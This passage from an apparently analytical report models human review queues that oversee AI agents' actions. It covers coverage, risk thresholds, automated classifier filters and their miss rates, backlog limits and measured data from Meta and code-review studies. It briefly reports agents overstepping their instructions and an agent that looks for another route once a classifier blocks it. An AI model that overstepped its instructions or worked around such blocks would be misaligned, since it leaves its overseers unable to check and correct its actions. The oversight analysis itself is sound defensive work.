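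### Evidence on speed and congestion

The clearest evidence that less time means less scrutiny comes from patents. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used data on 1.4 million applications to follow individual US examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. The time allowed per application falls by about half from the lowest to the highest grade in the study, for example from 45 hours to 23 for an application on artificial intelligence. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points.

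Patent examination closely resembles after-the-fact review, because an examiner who finds no reason to reject an application has to grant it. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the additional grants, since the time allowance changed with the promotion and not with the length of the working day. Grant rates are only an indirect measure of missed errors, but Frakes and Wasserman also present evidence that the additional patents were of lower quality, as judged by renewals and citations.

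By contrast, a comparison of radiology reports did not find that faster reports had more errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average, and those without errors took 25.0. The study had only 27 CT scans with errors, and the radiologists chose how long to spend on each case. If they spend longer on difficult scans, where errors are also more common, reports with errors can take just as long even if haste causes mistakes. The patent study avoids much of this problem because a rule changed the time allowance.

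Researchers disagree about how two US federal appeals courts responded to a surge of appeals. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) found that both overturned fewer civil decisions. But according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, Shay Lavie reads the same data as showing that only one court responded by reversing less often, while the other changed its procedures to absorb the extra work.

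People may also respond too little to a queue. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, worked out when someone making a diagnosis should run another test and when to stop because others are waiting. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested predictions of this kind in a laboratory experiment. Participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long, so they did worse than necessary on both accuracy and waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo's rule may therefore predict the direction of reviewers' adjustments but overestimate their size.

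Better tools might let people check faster without missing more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster, with no meaningful change in accuracy. In the model, this is a higher κ. But participants also became more confident, which could lead them to check less.

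### Telling a deliberate cut from fatigue

People who work with AI agents report checking less, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked less when little was at stake or time was short, but some did not notice at the time that their attention had slipped. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported clicking through familiar approval requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) also cut checking, keeping pace by sending more code around substantive review rather than by reviewing it faster.

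*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Falling review times alone are weak evidence. The English mammogram readers became 25% faster while clearing 95% to 97% of women throughout, but they did not miss more cancers.

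Comparing reviews at different backlogs and at different times since the reviewer's last break can help a team tell deliberate speeding up from fatigue. Reviewers who speed up deliberately should do so as the backlog grows, mostly on low-risk actions, and should stop when the queue clears, even late in a shift. Fatigue should grow with time on the task, affect dangerous actions too, and persist when the queue is short. Since backlogs often peak late in the day, the team needs data from busy mornings and quiet afternoons to separate the two. The team could plant errors to measure the effect on the catch rate. It would need about 80 planted errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.60.

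If reviewers are deliberately checking less thoroughly because of the backlog, the organisation can add reviewers, reduce arrivals or provide better tools. Telling reviewers to be more thorough would lengthen the queue. The organisation should also look at its incentives, because if managers count only completed reviews, reviewers have reason to cut their checking more than the congestion justifies.

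Remedies for fatigue include breaks, shorter shifts and the rotation between tasks that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends. But breaks reduce capacity. If each of the ten reviewers rests for ten minutes an hour, the team can complete only 83 reviews an hour. With 95 arrivals an hour and a 24-hour window, coverage would fall from nearly 100% to 88%. The breaks would then have to raise the catch rate by 14%, for example from 0.70 to 0.80, for the team to undo as many errors as before. With two more reviewers, the team could take the same breaks and still complete 100 reviews an hour.

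## Limiting what enters the queue

An organisation that cannot add reviewers can reduce the number of actions that reach them. It can send only some actions to review, let software check them first, slow the agents when the backlog grows, or hold certain actions until a reviewer has approved them. Selective review and automated checks let some actions stand without human review, while slowing agents and holding actions delay the work.

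| Control | What the organisation measures | Trigger | Actions left out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective review | Risk score, often also the backlog | Score below a threshold | Stand unreviewed | Errors among them |
| Automated first-stage review | Content of each action | Software finds nothing suspicious | Stand after the automated check alone | Errors the software misses |
| Slowing the agents | Backlog divided by review capacity | Ratio reaches a limit | Happen later or never | Lost speed |
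| Holding actions | Type of action | Action is irreversible or could do severe harm | Wait for a reviewer | Delay, including for sound actions |

### Coverage of admitted actions and of all actions

These controls can make coverage look better than it is. If the organisation counts only the actions it admits to the queue,

coverage of all actions = share admitted × coverage of admitted actions.

Suppose 150 actions an hour arrive, each with a 24-hour usable window, and the organisation admits 95 of them at random. The ten reviewers reach practically all 95 in time, so they cover 63% of all actions. They would cover slightly more, 67%, if the organisation admitted everything and dropped expired actions. Admission control cannot raise coverage above 1/ρ, because it adds no review time. But it shortens the average wait from almost a day to ten minutes, and it lets the organisation choose which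 actions to leave out.

Coverage depends heavily on which items the organisation counts as admitted to the queue. At Anthropic, for example, people review about 50 flagged transcripts each week out of roughly 100,000. Coverage is complete if only those 50 count as admitted, but about 0.05% if all the transcripts do.

### A threshold that follows the backlog

The simplest form of selective review uses a fixed cutoff, such as reviewing every action with at least a 3% chance of being wrong. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a cutoff that depends on both the length of the queue and the current reliability of the AI. In their model, an organisation should send a task to a person if

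expected harm from an AI error ≥ cost of a review + V(q + 1) − V(q).

Here q is the number of tasks waiting or under review, and V(q) is the total future cost under the best policy. V(q + 1) − V(q) is the future cost of making the queue one task longer, called the shadow price of capacity. The shadow price rises with q, which raises the threshold, so a busy team reviews only riskier tasks.

Suppose an error does €500 of harm and a review costs €5. When the shadow price is near zero, an action is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is at least 1%. If a backlog raises the shadow price to €10, the threshold rises to 3%.

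If the AI becomes less reliable and every score corresponds to twice the previous chance of error, an action scoring 1.5% is now worth reviewing at the same shadow price. But more actions pass this lower threshold, which lengthens the queue and raises the shadow price. If that price reaches €25, the threshold returns to 3%. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls when reliability worsens, but only by assuming that the added risk outweighs the added congestion. A team can't easily check that assumption in advance because it involves V.

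The paper's simulation is weak evidence for how much an adaptive threshold helps. In it, ten tasks arrive each minute, five reviewers each complete 1.2 a minute, and the cost of the AI's errors sometimes doubles. The reported cost is 58 a minute with a fixed threshold, 27 with one that follows the queue, and 26 with one that also follows reliability. But the fixed threshold left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 tasks among all five. By the M/M/c formulas and the paper's parameters, a fixed risk threshold of 0.30 would cost about 23 a minute, less than all three.

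The paper also gives a test for whether any threshold can work. For each level of reliability, the organisation decides which tasks are too risky to leave to the AI. If the average number of such tasks exceeds review capacity, either the queue grows without limit or some go unreviewed. Suppose the AI is unreliable a fifth of the time, and that 170 actions an hour need review in those periods and 80 in normal ones. The average is 98, just within the ten reviewers' capacity of 100. However, the test doesn't include a deadline. During an unreliable period the backlog grows by 70 an hour, so new actions start to miss a 24-hour window after 34 hours.

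### Deciding without forecasts

Calculating V requires knowing how often actions arrive and how often reliability changes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, give a rule that needs no such forecasts. They consider social media posts of K types. For each type, r is the expected harm per period if the software's decision stands without review, and ℓ is the number of periods during which people view the post. A prompt review therefore prevents rℓ of harm on average. The algorithm admits a post if

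βrℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where β = 1/√(Kℓ_max) and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of any type. With four types and a longest lifetime of 2,500 periods, β is 0.01. A type with r = 0.4 and the full lifetime enters the queue as long as no more than ten such posts are waiting. A type with r = 0.1 and a lifetime of 1,000 enters only if at most one is waiting. For scheduling, the algorithm multiplies each type's queue length by its review speed, and reviewers take the oldest post of the type with the largest product.

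Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with an idealised plan that knows all arrivals in advance and reviews admitted posts without delay. The extra harm under their rule grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime. It can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime if software decides everything, if people review everything, or under any fixed threshold that leaves some posts out. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the limit on extra harm under their rule rises tenfold, while the extra harm under the other policies can rise 100-fold. They prove that no deterministic rule can improve on the square root. The guarantee concerns how harm grows, so a team cannot use it to predict its own coverage.

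The rule depends on r, which the organisation learns only from posts that people review. In Lykouris and Weng's example of how this can go wrong, 95% of videos are harmful, but the software keeps them all because it has no reviewed videos to learn from. Text posts always form the longer queue, so reviewers almost certainly never open a video or discover the mistake. Their remedy is to reserve a separate place at the front of the queue for one post at a time, chosen because the software could learn from its label.

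Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, address the same problem for questions that a language model answers. Their algorithm assumes the model has the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far, so it sends unfamiliar kinds of answers to experts until it has enough evidence that the model is accurate on them. It also accounts for the expert backlog, but this reduced costs in their tests only when experts could not finish each question before the next arrived.

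### A cap on review time

An organisation may also limit review time directly. Naito proposes capping the total hours reviewers spend each week below the workload at which their error rate starts to rise. Proposition 2 of the proposal, *Flow-by-Flow*, applies to any review queue and has three parts.

1. Review time never exceeds the cap, however much arrives, because work that doesn't fit waits until the next period.
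2. The backlog stays bounded only if the organisation also limits what it admits, as the backlog recursion shows.
3. If demand grows at a compound rate g and the cap K stays fixed, a bounded backlog requires the admitted share to fall towards zero.

The third part holds because the team can admit only about K hours of work per period, while demand after t years is W₀(1 + g)^t. The admitted share is about K ÷ [W₀(1 + g)^t]. If 150 actions an hour arrive today and that number doubles every year, the ten reviewers can handle 67% of them now, 33% after a year, 8% after three years and 2% after five. Coverage of admitted actions could stay at 100% even as this share falls.

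Slower growth helps more than a one-off reduction in load. Naito calculates that cutting the annual growth rate from g to g′ at the start multiplies the time until overload by ln(1 + g)/ln(1 + g′). Cutting growth from 30% a year to 15% makes spare capacity last almost twice as long. A limit on submissions per person can slow growth, and the equivalent for agents would be a quota for each agent or department.

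Quotas give people a reason to work around them. When the European Patent Office started to charge for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. An agent with a quota of ten actions could similarly change a thousand records in one action. Naito therefore suggests a score based on several countable features, such as a document's length and number of references, with extra waiting time for high scores. No one has yet compared the score with actual review times. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed values, the whole design delays overload by a median of three years compared with enhanced supervision alone.

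### A filter that passes one action in ten

In automated first-stage review, software inspects every action and passes only suspicious ones to people. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions an hour, 20 of them wrong, and the filter passes 10% of all actions to the ten reviewers. If its sensitivity is 80%, the 100 actions it passes include 16 of the 20 errors and 84 sound actions.

The reviewers receive 100 actions an hour at six minutes each, which is exactly their capacity. With a 24-hour window and dropping, they reach practically all of them. At a catch rate of 0.80 and a reversal rate of 0.95, they undo about 12 errors an hour. Eight remain, including four that the filter missed. If the reviewers had instead picked 100 of the 1,000 actions at random, they would have undone only 1.5 errors an hour.

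If volume doubles, the same filter passes 200 actions an hour. The reviewers can reach only half of them, so they still undo 12 errors an hour, but now out of 40, and the number left in place rises from 8 to 28. The organisation can hire ten more reviewers or make the filter stricter. The table assumes a sensitivity of 65% for a filter that passes only 5% of actions.

| Actions per hour | Share passed to people | Reviewers | Errors the filter misses per hour | Errors undone per hour | Errors left per hour |
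|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 12 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 10 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 20 | 8 | 24 | 16 |

The stricter filter itself misses more errors, but fewer errors remain in place overall because unreviewed actions are now selected by risk score rather than by chance.

Even a very selective filter only postpones overload. By Naito's formula, removing 90% of the load buys 3.3 years if volume doubles annually.

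### The case for automated filters

An automated classifier can catch more dangerous actions than a person who has to approve one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

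The testers were not working on their own projects, and people who approve requests while doing something else are a weak baseline. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each action should do better. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

A filter can also have several stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick check that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With both stages, the filter blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the real cases. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate for the two-stage filter could be from about 9% to 30%.

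At 1,000 actions an hour, 20 of them errors, the quick check would flag about 102 actions and miss 1.3 errors an hour. Both stages together would flag about 21 actions and miss 3.4 errors. So an organisation with ten reviewers could send them nearly everything the quick check flags, and add the slower stage only once volume grows.

When Anthropic's system blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps the human workload small, but people see few of the classifier's individual decisions.

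### Shared blind spots

A second check adds less protection if it fails on the same actions as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The same cases can be difficult for both people and software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes this in screening mammography, where lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI.

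Different AI systems also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated judge from several vendors and found that their errors were correlated, so passing cases from one to another gained little. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models look for 150 errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. That combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models.

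An organisation can multiply the miss rates of two filters to get their combined miss rate only if the filters miss errors independently. Two filters that each miss 20% of errors together miss 4% if they are independent, but 12% if the second misses 60% of the errors the first lets through.

### Misses that nobody measures

A filter's own records don show how many errors it let through. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

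Part of the cause was how the company had connected its software. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125. A better judge would not have helped, because the gate responded only to technical failures and never used the judge's notes.

If a filter raises no false alarms, a team can estimate the true error rate by dividing the share of flagged actions by the filter's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 20%, the estimate is five times the flagged share. But if the filter flags nothing, the estimate is zero whatever the true rate. Only a random sample of unflagged actions can reveal the errors the filter missed.

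### A backlog limit for agents

Instead of choosing which actions to leave unreviewed, an organisation can stop agents from acting faster than people can check. In first-come order, the backlog divided by review capacity gives a new action's approximate wait, so agents should pause when

backlog ÷ cμ ≥ τ, or equivalently backlog ≥ cμτ.

For the ten reviewers, the limit is 2,400 waiting actions with a 24-hour window and 25 with a 15-minute window.

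Computer scientists have long used similar rules. *Earliest-deadline-first service in heavy-traffic acyclic networks* cites work by Lehoczky on a threshold that limits admission to reduce lateness. *Cucumber* (2022), a system that schedules computing jobs, simulates the queue for every new job and rejects the job if adding it would cause any job to miss its deadline. An organisation whose actions have reversal windows of different lengths needs a similar simulation, because a single limit on the backlog doesn't show which deadlines are at risk.

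The simple limit needs three adjustments.

- **Random review times.** An action that joins just below the limit of 25 has only about an even chance of a review within 15 minutes. To make that chance at least 95%, agents should pause at 17. With a 24-hour window, the corresponding limit is about 2,320, only 3% lower.
- **Batches.** The software should check the limit before a batch starts and count the whole batch. Otherwise 500 actions could begin when there is room for ten.
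- **Closing times.** When reviewers go home, cμτ overstates what they can do. The limit should be the number of reviews the team will complete during the next τ hours. For a team that works only on weekdays and has a 24-hour window, that number is zero from Friday at 17:00 until Sunday at 9:00, so agents should take no actions that need review during that time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a comparable trigger based on a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk level. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

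### What a pause costs

A pause delays actions so that reviews aren't late. Suppose agents attempt 150 actions an hour for 72 hours and 80 an hour after that, with a 24-hour window. The review backlog reaches 2,400 at hour 48. From then on, agents can act only 100 times an hour, and their postponed actions build up to 1,200 by hour 72. They clear these by hour 132. The pause delays 8,400 actions by an average of six hours, but every action gets a review in time.

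Without the pause, and with dropping, 1,200 actions would have expired. If 2% of them were wrong, reviewers could have undone about 18 errors. The pause adds 50,400 hours of delay, or about 2,800 hours for each error undone. If delaying one action by an hour costs the organisation €0.10, the pause is worthwhile only if the average error does more than about €280 of harm.

During a long overload, agents still act as fast as the team reviews, so a lower limit does not reduce the number of actions they can take. With a limit of 400 actions, reviews would start after four hours instead of 24, leaving more time for slow reviews and difficult reversals. However, agents would also pause during short peaks that the full window could have absorbed.

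### Holding the few and releasing the many

An organisation has to hold an irreversible action until someone approves it, because no later review can undo it. If 10 of the 150 actions an hour are irreversible and reviewers take them first, those that have to wait are delayed by an average of 40 seconds before the six-minute review. Holding all 150 would make every action wait behind a growing queue. The organisation also has to decide what happens if no reviewer is available, and *SARC* proposes denying the action.

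At the other extreme, some actions do so little harm that neither reviewing nor pausing them is worthwhile. Suppose an action saves €3 of staff time and has a 1% chance of causing €50 of damage. The expected harm is €0.50, so the organisation gains by letting it run unreviewed. If the possible damage is €5,000, the expected harm is €50 and the action should wait. An overloaded team can free as much reviewer time by exempting low-harm actions from review as by pausing the agents that take them, and the exemption causes no delay.

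In the example of 150 actions an hour, exempting 50 low-harm actions would let the ten reviewers reach the other 100 without any pause. They would still review 67% of all actions. The exemption is safe only if the organisation has classified the actions correctly and their harm does not add up, as it would if one fault affected thousands of small payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* limits automatic handling to actions that are low-risk and reversible, and keeps human review for those that are novel or that the system is unsure about.

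## What measured review queues show

The most detailed public data on human review queues come from social media and software development. A social media post can keep spreading while it waits for review, so any harm it does continues until someone removes it, much as in after-the-fact review. A code change usually takes effect only after approval, so a slow review delays the change but doesn't cause a missed reversal deadline. Researchers can therefore use code review data to test the models' assumptions about arrivals, capacity and reviewer behaviour, but not to measure how many reversal deadlines a team misses.

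### Facebook's simulator

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook, now Meta, used to plan the work of thousands of reviewers. A job enters a queue when a user reports a post or a classifier flags it. The simulator replays past jobs using their arrival times, classifier scores, review times, final decisions and each post's view counts over time. It also uses reviewers' log-in times and skills, and the settings that assign jobs to them. Jobs can move to another queue, for example because no available reviewer knows the language, or return later for another review.

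Paid hours overstate review capacity because a working day includes idle time. Makhijani and colleagues suggest estimating productive time by subtracting periods without mouse or keyboard activity.

They built a simulator because Facebook's queues violated the assumptions behind standard results such as the cμ rule:

1. Arrival and review rates changed over time, and capacity did not match arrivals.
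2. The harm from a post depends on its views, which don't have to follow the steadily steepening cost curve that the theory assumes, and on its severity, which nobody knows until the review.
3. The rule needs the rate at which harm is growing at each moment. Views arrive one at a time, so Facebook had to count them over some interval, and the theory doesn't specify how long that interval should be.

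These objections do not rule out all the models. The fluid approximation allows for overload and changing rates, and the scheduling rule of Gocmen and colleagues allows for harm that becomes clearer with time. Neither covers transfers between queues or reviewers with different skills. A simulator can include all of these at once, and it can also replace some experiments. If Facebook tried a new rule on half of its queues, the rule would change how much time reviewers who work on both halves had for the other half, which would distort the comparison.

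Gocmen also worked on QUEST, so the later rule is a sign of how thinking at Meta developed. But the published tests of that rule used YouTube view counts and do not measure how long posts on Meta's platforms wait today.

### Adding waiting time to risk

For reports that needed a fast response, Makhijani and colleagues simulated the priority score

priority = p_escalate + α × commit(t).

Here p_escalate is a classifier's estimate of the chance that the job will be escalated, and commit(t) increases with the time t that the job has waited. The weight α determines how much waiting counts. Reviewers take the job with the highest score.

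Suppose commit(t) is the number of hours waited and α is 0.02. After waiting 25 hours, a job with a 10% chance of escalation overtakes a new job with a 60% chance. With α = 0.1, it would take five hours. If α is zero, low-risk jobs may never get a review, and if α is very large, the score produces first-come, first-served order. In the simulations, raising α lengthened the turnaround of escalated jobs but reduced the share of jobs that missed the promised review time.

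A team with reversal deadlines would have to change the formula. If windows differ in length, the second term should depend on the time left instead of the time waited. The team would also have to drop expired actions, because otherwise their rising scores would eventually move them to the front of the queue.

### A queue close to full capacity

In one illustration, a site in Texas has 1,660 reviewer-hours available and 1,601 hours of work. If the site takes over another queue, its work rises to 1,653 hours. Utilisation then rises from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround rises from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

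This is close to what the M/M/c model predicts. Near full capacity, the mean wait is roughly inversely proportional to spare capacity, which falls here from 59 hours to 7, a factor of 8.4. Turnaround rises by a factor of 7.1. It should rise less than the wait because it includes the review itself, which takes no longer than before. The two factors are consistent if an average review takes about 34 seconds, which is plausible for a system where reviews last from a few seconds to many minutes.

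The agreement is only a consistency check, since the turnaround times come from the simulator and not from a real change in Texas. The averages also don't show the effect on deadlines. If waits were exponentially distributed, the share of jobs waiting more than an hour would rise from almost zero before the change to about 6% after it.

### Code changes at Meta

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the number of code changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year, and the number of significant lines per change by 106%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

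The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year. This share approximates coverage with a 24-hour window, but Adams and colleagues don't give its value.

Growth of this size soon uses up spare capacity. By Naito's formula, a team with a load of 0.8 and constant capacity would be overloaded in six and a half months if arrivals grew by 51% a year. If review time also grew in proportion to the number of lines, the work would triple in a year and the team would be overloaded in under two and a half months.

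Two of Meta's procedures come close to after-the-fact review. RADAR, an automated system, checks changes written by people and lets some of them take effect at once, with a human review afterwards. If a change also passes stricter checks, RADAR waives the later review. Changes written by bots can take effect after a set delay unless a person rejects them first. Logs from these procedures could show directly how often people review a change in time, but the study's metrics include neither that share nor the delay before the later reviews.

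RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into effect. Developers reverted those 331,720 at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these rates should be lower whether or not it reviews as well as a person would.

The risk model behind this selection gives some idea of how sensitive a real filter can be. Adams and colleagues cite an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The earlier example of a filter that passes one action in ten to reviewers assumed 80% sensitivity. At 60%, the ten reviewers would undo about 9 errors an hour instead of 12.

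### Longer waits at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use records from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of software teams, to compare changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, AI coding agents raised the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) by 23%. The effect on the number of completed tasks was small and not statistically significant.

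A November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and reports larger effects, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). After a firm adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, the wait for a reviewer by 59.9%, and the time from the start of review to approval by 58.5%. Completed tasks rose by 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

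If these percentages apply to the averages at a typical firm, then by Little's law the number of pull requests waiting for a reviewer grew by a factor of 1.357 × 1.599 ≈ 2.2.

The effect would often have been worse if review capacity had been fixed. If a team with a load of 0.8 receives 35.7% more work, its load rises to 1.09 and its backlog grows without limit. Firms avoided this partly by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. A team that only does review cannot add capacity this way.

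Review labour per pull request rose by about 6% (1.434/1.357), far less than the 58.5% increase in the time from first review to approval. Most of the extra time was probably spent waiting, for example while authors revised their code. A manager who counted all of that time as review work would greatly underestimate review capacity.

The M/M/c model also assumes that any reviewer can take any item. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A large engineering department therefore works more like several small teams than one large team.

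### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers reached that goal after ten months. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

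| Measure | Before the increase | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Total volume also tripled, so the number of such pull requests became about nine times as large.

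The number of changes with a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer commented on only about 11% more changes, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Thorough reviewing therefore behaved much like the fixed capacity in the queueing models. Reviewers handled most of their additional work by approving changes without comment.

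The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the revert rate is a weak measure of errors because developers can only revert mistakes that someone has noticed. The rate would be 1% if 2% of changes were wrong and developers noticed and reverted half of them, or if 4% were wrong and they noticed and reverted a quarter.

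Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after AI agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends rather than to the agents. The review figures for the single company have no such comparison group, so they do not show how much of the decline AI caused.

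### What reviewers report

Surveys show how the extra work feels to reviewers, but not how many errors they miss. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and then surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Shallow reviews had become more common, 47% said, while 19% said they had become less common. About 9% of those invited took part, so the results may overrepresent people with strong views about review.

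Developers who used AI review tools were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of reviews, perhaps because those with the most reviews had more reason to try the tools. Yet 78% of respondents thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought that it had made them faster. Faster reviewers can still fall behind if the number of incoming reviews grows more than their speed does.

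The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At that rate, ten developers provide 60 to 100 hours of review a week, compared with 400 for ten full-time reviewers. The developers' capacity also varies with their other duties. One interviewee said that developers kept asking when they were supposed to do their own work.

### An open-source backlog

Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project, cannot assign more staff to review. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October and were still increasing in December. If the rise to 500 took two months, new pull requests outnumbered those merged or closed by only about three a day.

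The arrivals also came in bursts. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb believes most of the new submissions came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human checking. Maintainers elsewhere have similar complaints. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 61% of respondents considered low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 26% who considered them a major problem.

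DataFusion now limits each outside contributor to three open pull requests, which would have reduced the burst of 12 to three. This does not limit the total, because the number of contributors can grow. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. An organisation could set a similar limit for each agent, but its total backlog could still grow if people can freely start new agents.

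The maintainers also close pull requests more readily when authors don't answer comments or simply paste in an agent's reply. When they close one without reviewing it, the project loses at most a useful contribution, whereas dropping an expired action can leave an error in place.

### Estimating coverage from a log

None of these studies measures the share of actions reviewed before their reversal deadline. A team can measure this itself if its software records each action when it occurs. If the software creates a record only when someone opens the action for review, the data will leave out the actions nobody opened.

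| What to record | What the team can calculate |
|---|---|
| Time of the action | Arrival rate and burstiness |
| End of the reversal window | Usable window |
| Start of the review, if any | Wait and coverage |
| End of the review, and time spent working on it | Review capacity and reviews that finished too late |
| Outcome of the review | Share of actions that reviewers judge wrong |
| Start, end and success of the reversal | Time needed for reversals and share that work |

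The reversal deadline may change after the action, for example when the recipient of a transfer collects the money early, so the software should update the recorded deadline. A reversal should count as successful only if someone has checked the result, including whether the reversal destroyed later work. To estimate the catch rate, the team also has to mark planted errors in the log.

At Facebook, two users who reported the same post created two jobs, and jobs could move between queues or reopen. The team should therefore link all jobs to the original action and use the earliest substantive review, so that an action with five reports counts only once.

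To calculate coverage, the team should count only actions whose usable windows had closed by the end of the log. If the window is 24 hours and the log ends at noon on Monday, the team should leave out every action taken after noon on Sunday, including those already reviewed. Some of the unreviewed actions may still be reviewed in time, so counting them as missed would make coverage too low, and leaving out only the unreviewed ones would make it too high. If windows vary, the cutoff should allow for the longest one, because otherwise the most recent part of the data would contain only actions with short windows.

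This estimate is always at least one window out of date, so the team still needs to watch the current backlog. The team should also calculate coverage separately for each day or week, since missed deadlines cluster in busy periods. A month with thousands of actions may contain only two or three such periods, so the estimate is less precise than you would expect from the number of actions.

Estimating the coverage of erroneous actions requires an audit of actions that were not reviewed in time. Suppose reviewers reach 9,000 of 10,000 actions in time and find 90 errors. The team then checks a random 100 of the other 1,000 and finds five errors, which suggests about 50 errors among the 1,000. If reviewers and auditors are equally good at recognising errors, the coverage of erroneous actions is 90/140, or 64%, compared with 90% for all actions. With only 100 audited actions, the true figure could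 be from about 44% to 85%.

### Averages that leave out unreviewed actions

Many teams report the average wait of the actions they reviewed. If a team drops expired actions, this average can look acceptable no matter how many actions expire before review, because no reviewed action waited longer than the usable window.

Suppose the ten reviewers work in first-come order and the queue drops any action they don't reach within its 15-minute window. Doubling arrivals from 200 to 400 actions an hour then halves coverage, the share of actions that reviewers reach, from 50% to 25%. The average wait for reviewed actions barely changes, rising from about 14.4 minutes to 14.8.

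Overall completion times can improve while review gets worse. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the 90th-percentile time from a pull request's first commit to its completion peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. The overall time fell because more pull requests skipped thorough review. The share of merged pull requests that received a thorough review fell from a peak of 48% before the mandate to 21%.

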